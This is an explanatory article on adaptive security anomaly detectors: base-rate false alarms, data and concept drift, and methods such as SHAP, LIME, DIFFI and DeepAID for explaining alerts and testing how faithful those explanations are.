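# Explaining and tracing the decisions of security anomaly detectors that keep learning

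## Detectors that keep learning, and the people who answer their alerts

In computer security, an anomaly detector is a program that learns from past activity what is ordinary for a user, a machine or a network, and raises an alert when something departs from it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a technical report that James P. Anderson wrote about nineteen years earlier. Anderson reasoned that an intruder using somebody else's account adds to the account's normal activity, so the intrusion should show up in the logs as odd hours or an abnormal volume of data read. The main alternative is to define suspicious activity in advance with rules, which catch only what their writer foresaw. An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has described yet, but it also flags harmless activity that is new.

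Normal activity changes over time, so many anomaly detectors are adaptive, meaning that their parameters, baselines or thresholds change after deployment as they learn from new data or feedback. These changes keep a detector useful but make its past decisions harder to explain. When an auditor asks in spring about an alert from the previous autumn, the version of the detector that raised it may no longer exist.

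### From an event to an alert

A detector works on input features, which are measurements that engineers choose to take from the logs, such as megabytes uploaded, the country a user connected from, or whether the account has opened this application before. The baseline is the detector's current summary of the normal values of those features. The anomaly score measures how far a new event departs from the baseline, and the detector raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

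Microsoft's security-monitoring product, Sentinel, has all of these parts. It compares each user with their own history, their peers and the whole organisation, and scores every anomaly between 0 and 1. Customers can tune the thresholds of some detections, including one for excessive uploads. Microsoft warns that these anomalies are not necessarily malicious, or even suspicious.

A much smaller detector is enough to show the mechanics. It watches one feature of one account, the number of megabytes uploaded each day. The account uploads about 100 MB a day, with a spread of 20 MB (the spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a day's upload from the mean). The score counts how many spreads the day's upload lies above the mean:

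score = (today's upload − mean) / spread

An alert fires when the score exceeds 3, which here means an upload above 160 MB. One day the account uploads 400 MB. The score is (400 − 100) / 20 = 15, so the detector raises an alert.

After scoring the day, the detector updates its baseline:

new mean = 0.9 × old mean + 0.1 × today's value

The spread stays fixed at 20 MB to keep the arithmetic simple, though a real detector would usually re-estimate it too. Statisticians call the rule for updating the mean an exponentially weighted moving average. Today's upload has a weight of 0.1, yesterday's 0.09 and the day before's 0.081, and the last seven days together make up about half of the mean. The rule makes no exception for days that raised an alert, so the 400 MB goes into the baseline like any other value.

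### Who answers the alerts, and why most of them are false

Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. The team first triages each alert, which means quickly judging whether it deserves investigation. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate those that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that raised no alert and do forensic analysis.

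Most of what tier 1 sees is not an attack, and this would be so even with a very good detector. Axelsson's own example shows why. Take a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which touches ten records. Then 20 records are hostile and 999,980 are not. Suppose the detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 1,000. It raises 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

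20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises the share of alarms that are real to only about 17%. Real alarms outnumber false ones only when the rate falls to around one in 100,000 records, and Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching most attacks. Catching more of the hostile records helps surprisingly little. At that rate, about two thirds of alarms are real if the detector catches every hostile record, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them.

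Axelsson acknowledged that he assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. But the result comes from the scarcity of attacks, and it holds even if the other numbers change quite a lot. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) re-examined the argument two decades later and concluded that it still holds. The upload detector has the same problem. If daily uploads followed a bell curve, an ordinary day would exceed 3 spreads about once in 740. A company with 10,000 such accounts would get 13 or 14 alerts every day from chance alone, and real upload volumes have more extreme days than a bell curve does.

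The best measurement from a working SOC comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose SOC has nine members. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and from 2020 on a router handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of all the alerts had any connection with a successful attack. The alerts came from rules at one research site with an unusually open network, so this figure is not the error rate of anomaly detectors, but it gives an idea of what triage is like. Despite their volume, the network alerts could not have caught 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

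Yang and colleagues also classified the rest of the alerts. At least 27% were failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the alert correctly matched what it was meant to match, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* and also found that benign triggers explained most of the supposed false positives. "False alarm" can therefore mean either that the detector made an error or that it correctly flagged legitimate activity. If the 400 MB upload turns out to be a scheduled backup rather than theft, the detector still measured it correctly, and the upload was still unusual.

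### Why the data does not hold still

Researchers distinguish two kinds of drift, or change over time. If X is the features of an event and Y is whether it is an attack, data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of events that the detector sees. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance that an event with given features is an attack. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives both definitions and the alternative names, virtual drift and real drift respectively. Many papers use "concept drift" for any change.

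When a company moves its files to cloud storage, everyone's uploads rise, which is data drift. If attackers start stealing data through the same storage service, an upload that looks exactly like last month's is now more likely to be theft, which is concept drift. The two often occur together. The move to the cloud itself causes both, because once honest staff make large uploads every day, a large upload is weaker evidence of theft than it used to be.

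Security data drifts often. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, point to new protocols and software, which alter the traffic, and to changes in how users and attackers behave. An attacker can also deliberately feed a detector misleading data to shift what it treats as normal. Drift can be abrupt, build gradually over months, or recur with the seasons.

Correct labels would help to tell these cases apart, but security teams lack them. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling even 0.01% of a stream of more than a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. Hinder and colleagues explain that without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in P(X). Concept drift can move the line between attack and normal use without changing P(X), which is why *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) treats it as harder to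 observe and more damaging. The upload detector has no labels. Its mean will adjust to the move to cloud storage within weeks, but the detector will not register that attackers have begun to use the service.

### Four ways a detector adapts

The upload detector has a rolling baseline, the simplest arrangement, in which each new observation reduces the influence of older ones. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) applies the same kind of moving average to each user's log-in rate and download volume, and also adjusts each user's alert threshold according to a "trust score". Sentinel has no standing baseline. Microsoft states that the product compiles a new one for each use, from a lookback window that depends on the question: 180 days for whether a user has ever opened an application before, ten days for whether the application is uncommon for that user, and five for an unusual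 number of newly added devices. The same action can therefore be common one week and uncommon the next, even if nobody has changed the settings.

Other teams retrain on a schedule. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google in which deliberately loose rules pick out possibly hostile command lines and a trained classifier scores them. The classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector, but it has the same kind of update cycle. Each retraining produces a new model and a new threshold. The team sets the threshold partly so that the model would have raised a chosen average number of tickets a day on past logs. Whether a command line becomes a ticket therefore depends partly on how many tickets the analysts can handle, and a score high enough to raise a ticket under one model may be too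 low under the next.

A third arrangement is to retrain when the data appears to have shifted. The system in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), built for network intrusion detection, measures how far new traffic deviates from the model's internal representation of old traffic, and updates the model when the deviation is large enough. Such a deviation is hard to interpret because a new normal pattern and an attack both look unlike the baseline. The detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes them by persistence, accepting a sustained shift as normal and treating an isolated deviation as an anomaly. That seems reasonable for machinery that wears out, but less so against a patient attacker. Kuppa and Le-Khac sketch an attack in which an intruder who controls some of a plant's sensors alters their readings so slowly that neither the intrusion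 detector nor the drift monitor reacts, and the system records the false readings as normal.

Finally, a detector can learn from analysts' verdicts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a paper on visual inspection rather than security, surveys the options, which are to reweight or retrain the model, move only the threshold, or directly edit the stored examples of normality. At Google, analysts' ticket decisions become training data. Momeni and colleagues concede that these labels can be wrong, since an analyst may escalate or close a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command line that raised it. The system also reduces each verdict's weight to zero over 180 days so that the model follows recent activity.

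Forgetting on a schedule seems useful, because exceptions made without it tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written detection rules. When a rule is too noisy, its maintainers add an exclusion to stop it firing in certain circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% remain in force after three years. These rules aren't learned, so the numbers don't carry over to adaptive detectors, but analysts who use those detectors face the same pressure to silence noisy alerts. Their decisions are also harder to trace, because an exclusion leaves a dated line in a file's history, while a verdict used to retrain a model does not.

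Teams accept all this because the gains can be large. Momeni and colleagues ran a fixed model and a daily retrained one over a year of distinct command lines from Google's logs, looking for reverse shells (connections that hand an outsider control of a machine). The fixed model found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained model found the same 43 and ten more, with 30 false alarms. The comparison covers one kind of attack at one company, and it can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of the analysts' labels. Still, a security team that saw those figures probably wouldn't stop retraining its detector just to make it easier to audit.

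### Three questions about one alert

An analyst opens the alert on the 400 MB upload and wants to know why. That can mean at least three things.

Explaining an alert can mean saying why the detector flagged the event, for example because the volume lay 15 spreads above the mean. A score based on a single feature needs no further explanation, but when there are several hundred features, an explanation method has to divide the score among them.

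It can also refer to what the detector had learned by then. That morning, the detector held a mean of 100 MB, a spread of 20 MB and a threshold of 3. By the next day the mean had moved, so inspecting the live detector gives the wrong answer. Getting the right one requires an audit trail, which is a set of stored records from which someone can establish the old state and, ideally, run the event through it again.

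It can also mean asking whether the verdict was right, and somebody really was stealing data. Neither the explanation nor the audit trail settles this, because the owner of the account may have sent a client a long video. To find out, the analyst has to look outside the detector, at where the data went, what else happened on the machine, and what the owner says when asked. This is slow. At the supercomputing centre, the investigation that followed a successful attack took 53 days on average. An alert can be false even when the explanation matches exactly what drove the score and the records are complete, and by Axelsson's arithmetic most alerts will be false.

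## How an anomaly score is explained after the fact

The upload detector's score depends on one feature, so it needs no separate explanation, but few working detectors are that simple. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) class linear formulas and decision trees as readable in themselves, and neural networks and large collections of trees as black boxes. For a black box, an analyst needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. One very common kind, feature attribution, divides the score among the input features.

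### Dividing a score between two features

Suppose a detector scores each session on upload volume and login hour together. An employee logs in at 3 a.m. and uploads far more than usual, and the session scores 9. To divide the 9 between volume and hour, we need to know what the score would have been without the odd volume, or without the odd hour. The detector can't score a session with either value missing, so attribution methods fill in the value from reference data, a sample of ordinary events. Here the reference data are sessions of people who work days. To find the score for volume alone, the method keeps the real upload volume, pairs it with the login hour from each reference session in turn, and averages the resulting scores.

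| Kept from the real session | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 1 |
| Volume alone | 4 |
| Hour alone | 2 |
| Both | 9 |

If we add volume first, it raises the score from 1 to 4, so it contributes 3 and the hour then contributes 5. If we add the hour first, it contributes 1 and volume then contributes 7. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over both. Volume receives (3 + 7) / 2 = 5 and the hour receives (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The analyst sees a starting score of 1, plus 5 for volume and 3 for the hour, for a total of 9.

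For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average score when the method keeps only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always 1/2.

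Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value formula. They showed that this formula gives the only additive way to divide a score among features that meets three conditions. The attributions and the starting score must add up to the actual score. A missing feature must receive nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

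Even when SHAP values meet these conditions, they can still hide an interaction between features that an analyst would want to know about. In the rise from 1 to 9, volume adds 3 points on its own and the hour adds 1. The other 4 points appear only when a large upload happens at night. SHAP splits those 4 equally between the two features and reports 5 for volume and 3 for the hour, so the analyst can't tell from these values that the combination produced half of the rise.

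A feature's attribution also depends on the reference data. For example, a 3 a.m. login would get little or no attribution if the reference data came from night-shift workers. The simple upload detector's score is a linear formula, and Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution in such a formula is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference average. If the reference uploads average 100 MB, a 400 MB upload gets an attribution of (1/20) × (400 − 100) = 15, which is the whole score.

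### Estimating Shapley values when there are many features

The number of feature combinations grows from four with two features to about 10³⁰ with a hundred. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating the values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every kind of model. Software therefore has to estimate them or exploit the structure of a particular model.

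Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator, samples combinations of features. For each combination, it keeps the event's real values for those features, fills in the rest from the reference data and runs the detector on the result to get a score. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the scores, with each feature coded as 1 (kept) or 0 (replaced). The coefficients are the estimated attributions. Combinations that keep almost all the features or almost none get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights so that a regression on every combination would return the exact Shapley values.

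Kernel SHAP works with any detector because it needs only the detector's scores. However, it usually treats features as independent when it fills in values, which can create impossible events, such as a session with a 400 MB upload and no outgoing packets. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020) object in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* that scores for such events may reveal little about how a model treats real ones. The problem seems worse for anomaly detectors than for most models, because detectors are meant to give impossible combinations high scores.

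### Following an event through an isolation forest

An isolation forest is a popular anomaly detector made of many random trees, typically 100. Each tree takes a small sample of past events and keeps splitting it. At every split it picks a feature at random and a threshold at random between the lowest and highest values present, and sends each event left or right. The tree stops when every event sits alone or when it reaches a depth limit. An unusual event tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Carletti and colleagues give the score as

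score = 2^(−average depth / c)

where *c* depends on the size of the sample and is about 10.2 for 256 events. An event with an average depth of 4 scores 0.76, and one with an average depth of 7 scores 0.62.

TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models made of trees. For each combination of features, it sends the event down every tree. It follows the event's own branch when a split uses a feature in the combination. When a split uses a feature that was left out, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training events that went each way. It handles all the combinations together as it moves through the tree, so it computes exact SHAP values without sampling. This variant uses the training-event counts at each branch as its reference data, while another variant takes a separate reference sample. On an isolation forest, TreeSHAP divides the average depth among the features instead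 of the anomaly score, because the depth is a plain average over trees and the score is not.

DIFFI, the method that Carletti and colleagues propose, uses the paths directly and needs no reference sample. For a single event, it visits every split on the event's path through every tree and credits the feature used there with

1 / (depth at which the event ended) − 1 / (maximum depth)

Local-DIFFI explains an isolation forest's score for a session by measuring how much each feature helped isolate it. In each tree, every split on the session's path adds 1/(number of splits on the path) − 1/(maximum depth) to the total for the feature it uses. The method then divides each feature's total by the number of times the feature appeared, because the forest picks features at random and some appear more often by chance. Suppose two trees have a maximum depth of 8. The first isolates the session with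 one split on volume, which adds 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 to volume's total. The second takes four splits, on hour, country, hour and volume, and each adds 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125. Volume's total is 1.0 from two appearances, so its importance is 0.5. Hour has 0.25 from two appearances and country has 0.125 from one, so both have an importance of 0.125. The analyst can rank the features by importance, but these values don't add up to the anomaly score as SHAP values do.

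Within one tree, DIFFI credits every split on the path equally, even if one split did nearly all the isolating. *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExIFFI, which weights each split by the number of training events that reached it divided by the number that then went the same way as the event being explained. A split that sends 2 of 200 training events the same way as the event gets a weight of 100, and one that sends 190 of 200 that way gets about 1.05.

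Arcudi and colleagues designed ExIFFI to explain the scores of extended isolation forests, whose splits are sloped planes that combine several features. Ordinary isolation forests split on one feature at a time, which can leave regions where a clearly anomalous event gets a low score. ExIFFI divides each sloped split's weight among the features according to the direction of the plane, while on an ordinary forest it gives a split's whole weight to one feature.

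### Fitting a simple model around one event

LIME works with any detector that returns a score. It makes many altered copies of the event, scores them all, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. This model, called a local surrogate, only has to imitate the detector near that event. Its coefficients serve as the explanation. If the event is a session, an analyst might learn from them that each extra 10 MB of data raises the score by 0.2 near that session.

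A LIME coefficient describes how the score responds to small changes in a feature, which can differ from what raised the score. An isolation forest's thresholds all lie within the range of its training data, so once an upload is larger than any in that data, making it even larger doesn't change the score. If every altered copy of such an upload is also above that range, LIME will give volume a coefficient near zero, even though volume caused the alert. A wider neighbourhood avoids this but makes LIME's straight-line approximation of the detector less accurate. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's neighbourhood weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its attributions may not add up to the score.

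### What an autoencoder fails to reproduce

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an event into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the event from them. Engineers train it on normal activity only, so it rebuilds normal events well and strange ones badly, and the anomaly score is the average squared error over all features. The simplest explanation lists the errors that went into that average. With three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it might look like this:

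| Feature | Actual value | Rebuilt value | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload volume | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Login hour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Files opened | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Volume accounts for 78% of the total error, the hour for 20% and files opened for 2%. The analyst also gets the rebuilt value, which is roughly what the network would have produced for a normal session.

An autoencoder compresses all of an event's features together before rebuilding them, so a strange login hour can distort the compressed form and make the network rebuild an ordinary file count badly. The feature with the largest reconstruction error is therefore often, but not always, the unusual one.

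### The nearest event that would not have raised an alert

A ranking of features doesn't show which values would have been acceptable. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) identifies this limitation in SHAP, DIFFI and ExIFFI. A counterfactual explanation supplies the missing information by giving the smallest change to an event that would have changed the detector's decision. The upload detector, for example, would have raised no alert if the upload had been 160 MB, its threshold, instead of 400 MB.

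With a hundred features and a neural network, a program has to search for the change. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, built such a search for security detectors. They argue that a detector trained only on normal data has never learned what an attack looks like, so the sensible thing to explain is why the event fell outside normal. For an autoencoder, DeepAID looks for a normal counterpart *x\** to the anomaly *x* that minimises

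distance between *x\** and *x* + λ × (number of features that differ)

on condition that the reconstruction error of *x\** stays below the alert threshold. The constant λ sets how strongly the search prefers to change few features. No efficient method solves this exactly, so DeepAID approximates:

1. It starts from the anomaly itself, or from a point close to it.
2. It adjusts the features by gradient descent, moving the error towards a level just under the threshold while keeping the event close to the original.
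3. It finds the feature with the most influence on the result and resets the others to their original values.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, by default for 20 rounds, and reports the few features that mattered most.

DeepAID outputs a short table of real values beside their normal counterparts. In one example, a machine was scanning its local network for other devices. The table showed that it had sent about 100,000 packets in a short window, against 10,000 in the counterpart, and that packet lengths hardly varied. An expert could recognise a scan from these values. Another alert was false. The table gave a correlation coefficient of 10²⁸ against a normal value of 1, and since no correlation can exceed 1, the cause was probably a bug in the code that computed the features.

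Han and colleagues also adapted the search to detectors that predict the next entry in a system log. If the last entry caused the alert, DeepAID replaces it with the network's most probable entry. Otherwise it changes earlier entries until the sequence becomes likely enough. For autoencoders, the search looks for a counterpart just inside the threshold, so an analyst shouldn't take it for typical behaviour. In the upload example, the counterpart is 160 MB a day, but the account normally sends 100 MB.

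### Alerts that depend on earlier traffic

Many network detectors judge a packet partly by the packets that came before it. In a port scan, for example, each connection attempt may look harmless by itself. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *xNIDS* that LIME and SHAP explain such detectors poorly because they alter only the current packet and ignore the earlier ones. These methods also treat the fields of a packet as independent, although TCP and UDP fields, for instance, are mutually exclusive.

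xNIDS first works out how much history matters. It rescores the current packet with a limited number of earlier ones, doubles that number if the score moves too far from the original, and halves it if the score holds. It then tries leaving out all the packets from one host, or all those using one protocol, and drops them for good if the score still holds. Next it generates altered copies of what remains, concentrating on the most recent packets, and fits a surrogate model to the scores. The fitting procedure puts related fields into groups and keeps only a few groups, and a few fields within each. The analyst gets a short list of fields, such as an address, a protocol and a port.

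Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four neural-network detectors and report that it beat earlier methods on fidelity, brevity, completeness and stability. They also turn the list of fields into firewall rules. They warn that an overly broad rule, such as one that blocks all TCP traffic from a host, would also stop legitimate work. A narrow rule can do so too if the alert was false, because the explanation correctly identifies the fields that drove the score even when the score is wrong.

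Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, address a different weakness of such output. Their framework, EXP-SEC, explains alerts from the same class of detector in terms that fit analysts' knowledge of the field.

### The cost at alert volume

The methods differ widely in how much extra computing each alert needs.

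| Method | Detectors it suits | Extra work for each alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error | Autoencoders | Almost none, since the detector has already computed the errors |
| DIFFI, ExIFFI | Isolation forests | One trip along the event's path in each tree |
| TreeSHAP | Models made of trees | One pass over the branches of each tree |
| DeepAID | Neural networks that allow gradient calculations | A few rounds of gradient steps |
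| LIME | Any that return a score | Often thousands of scores, then a fit |
| Kernel SHAP | Any that return a score | Often thousands of combinations, each scored with many reference events, then a fit |
| xNIDS | Neural networks that read sequences of traffic | Repeated scoring to choose the history, then sampling and a fit |

Carletti and colleagues timed DIFFI at 0.023 seconds per event and SHAP at 0.221 seconds on artificial data with six features. On glass-sample data with nine features, the times were 0.019 and 0.109 seconds. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021), by another group, reports that DIFFI is orders of magnitude faster. DIFFI's advantage probably depends on the number of features and which version of SHAP the researchers used. For neural networks, Han and colleagues timed several methods on 2,000 anomalies and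 found that DeepAID was at least a hundred times faster than both LIME and CADE, a method for explaining drifted data.

How much these differences in speed matter depends on how many events need an explanation. Axelsson's example installation raises about 1,020 alarms a day, which SHAP would explain in under four minutes at 0.221 seconds each. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied received up to 134,000 alerts a day. At the same speeds, one processor explaining those alerts in turn would need a little over eight hours with SHAP and 51 minutes with DIFFI. A team can avoid most of this computation by explaining an alert only when an analyst opens it, but the risk is that an adaptive detector may have changed by then.

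### Testing whether an explanation matches the detector

An explanation has high fidelity if it matches what drives the detector's output, whether or not that output is correct. People can't judge fidelity by how sensible an explanation looks. For example, Carletti and colleagues trained an isolation forest mainly on window glass and had it flag headlamp glass. DIFFI usually ranked barium and aluminium highest, as Carletti and colleagues expected from how headlamps are made, while SHAP usually ranked magnesium second. The researchers count this in DIFFI's favour, but the forest may have relied on magnesium, in which case SHAP's explanation was more faithful.

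A better test is to replace the features that the explanation ranks highest with ordinary values, such as their medians in the training data, and score the altered event with the same detector. If those features drove the score, it should change a lot. The tester then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features and compares the two changes in score.

In the 3 a.m. session, replacing volume with a day worker's typical value would lower the score from 9 to about 2, a 78% drop. Replacing the hour would lower it to about 4, a 56% drop. Volume matters more than the hour in both this test and SHAP. Its SHAP attribution was only 5, but replacing it lowers the score by about 7 because all 4 points from the combination of volume and hour disappear too.

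Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, ran this test on ExIFFI, using an isolation forest and a public set of payment transactions with 376 features. Replacing the top-ranked feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. With 20 features, the ratio fell to 12.2. Ozechi expected a fall because a larger random set is more likely to include an important feature. ExIFFI clearly finds features that affect the forest's scores.

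The score changes behind these ratios were small. In the first test period, replacing the top five features moved the original forest's score by about 3.5% on average. Those five features held 18% of the importance that ExIFFI had assigned, and the rest was spread thinly over hundreds of others. A short list of top features can therefore be far better than chance and still leave out most of what produced the score. Isolation forest scores occupy a narrow range, so a 3.5% change might cancel some alerts, but Ozechi measured the absolute change in score, not whether it crossed a threshold. He also stresses that he tested one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

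Han and colleagues used a stricter criterion, the share of anomalies that the detector reclassifies as normal after the replacement. With only a tenth of the features replaced, DeepAID outperformed every competing method by more than 50%. However, the test favoured DeepAID, which searches for exactly the values that make the detector classify an event as normal. Han and colleagues also consider LIME unsuited to detectors trained without examples of attacks, so they had to train a substitute network for it to explain. The substitute may account for some of LIME's poor result.

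Replacing a feature's value to test an explanation can also give misleading results. Setting one field to its median can produce an impossible event, which may raise the score for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Features that carry the same information cause the opposite error. Kitsune, a network detector that Han and colleagues used in their tests, computes more than 100 statistics for each packet, many of them the same quantity over different time windows. If a tester replaces the one-second average of packet length but not the three-second average, the score may hardly change, and a feature that did drive the alert will look irrelevant.

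## Where explanations fail even if the detector never changes

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still mislead the analyst. Those tests can't show whether the detector was wrong, or whether the analyst is using the attributions to answer a question they don't address. Both problems can occur even if the detector is never updated.

### Faithful explanations of false alerts

KAIROS is an intrusion detector that turns a computer's audit log into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each link is one logged event, such as a process opening a file. A neural network predicts the type of each event from the earlier activity of the two nodes it links. The worse the prediction, the higher the event's anomaly score. KAIROS then looks for 15-minute windows with many high scores and raises an alert when a run of such windows involves the same processes or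 files.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) added explanations to KAIROS by searching for the few links that most affect the score. It was tested on one recorded attack, in which a web server started a command shell that then contacted an outside address. Deleting the link between the web server and the shell lowered the anomaly score by 78% and removed the alert. Deleting a link that PROVEX had ranked low changed the score by 3%, and the alert stayed. By the usual tests, these explanations have high fidelity.

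After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some rare but harmless events. PROVEX explained these faithfully too, by pointing to links that were somewhat unusual, such as a maintenance process doing something out of the ordinary. Dhanuka and Rastogi concede that such an explanation might justify a false positive. The analyst sees a short list of odd events whether or not there was an attack, and the list would pass a deletion test either way. In Axelsson's example, about 2% of alarms are real, so even a perfectly faithful method would explain about fifty false alarms for every real one.

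Dhanuka and Rastogi reply that the explanation can also expose the detector's mistake. An analyst who learns that the detector fired only because of an uncommon maintenance job can dismiss the alert, and an engineer can correct the detector. This seems right when the analyst recognises the job, but it is less convincing for a rare event that nobody in the SOC recognises. They ran no formal study with analysts to find out how often each happens.

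### Methods that disagree about the same decision

An analyst who doubts one explanation may try a second method and get a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the attribution values themselves, since LIME reports the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP reports shares of the output.

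Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Suppose SHAP's top three features for an alert are volume, hour and country, while LIME's are hour, volume and files opened. The lists share two of three features, so their "feature agreement" is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their "rank agreement" is 0.

They then compared six methods on models that classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They gave each method enough samples that adding more barely changed its output, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the results. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but on the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. The methods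 may therefore disagree strongly about detectors with hundreds of features, but the study included no security data.

*Extending XReason* (2025) uses security data from CICIDS-2017, a public collection of network traffic. Its method finds a minimal set of features that provably accounts for a model's decision. The feature rankings from SHAP and LIME had average correlations of only 0.14 and 0.18 with the rankings from this method, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SHAP gave identical rankings when run twice, so repeating it would not have revealed the disagreement. The low correlations don't prove that SHAP was wrong, because the paper treats its own method as the correct answer, and finding a minimal set of features is a different task from dividing a score among features.

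The best general defence of explanation methods that give conflicting results is that they measure different things. For an extremely large upload, LIME's near-zero coefficient and SHAP's large attribution can both be right.

The defence only works if people choose a method to suit their question, and Krishna and colleagues found little evidence that they do. They showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. An analyst who relied on intuition in triage would favour whichever explanation agreed with what they already suspected. Of 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed checking a measure such as fidelity.

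*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with an adjustable degree of agreement. It also recommends treating explanations as one check among several. Agreement would simplify an analyst's work, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Even a single method can give inconsistent explanations. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that a standard method could select different links when its starting values changed slightly, especially when the graph contained several redundant paths. They added a method that averages over many possible selections and estimates how certain each link's importance is, but the analyst's report omits those estimates.

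### What an attribution doesn't reveal about a different event

Analysts often want to know how a slightly different event would have scored. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many models, inferring this from feature attributions can be no better than guessing. For example, a large positive attribution for volume does not guarantee that a smaller upload would have scored lower.

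With the upload detector, for example, SHAP attributes the 400 MB upload's whole score of 15 to volume. Near 400 MB, the score rises with volume, from 14 at 380 MB to 16 at 420 MB.

Another detector could give the same scores to all the reference uploads, and also 15 at 400 MB, but have a score that falls from 16 at 380 MB to 14 at 420 MB. A slightly smaller upload would then have scored higher. The attribution for volume would still be 15, because with a single feature SHAP uses only the event's score and the average reference score.

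The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the event's score and the average reference score. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties.

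There are two further assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with some of the reference data lying outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about. The detector must also come from a class of models flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the event with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but isolation forests don't meet it as stated, because their scores change in steps.

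Take any rule that answers the analyst's question from the attribution alone. Its sensitivity is the chance that it answers "yes" when a smaller upload really would score lower, and its specificity is the chance that it answers "no" when it wouldn't. Bilodeau and colleagues take each of these for the model on which the rule does worst, and prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

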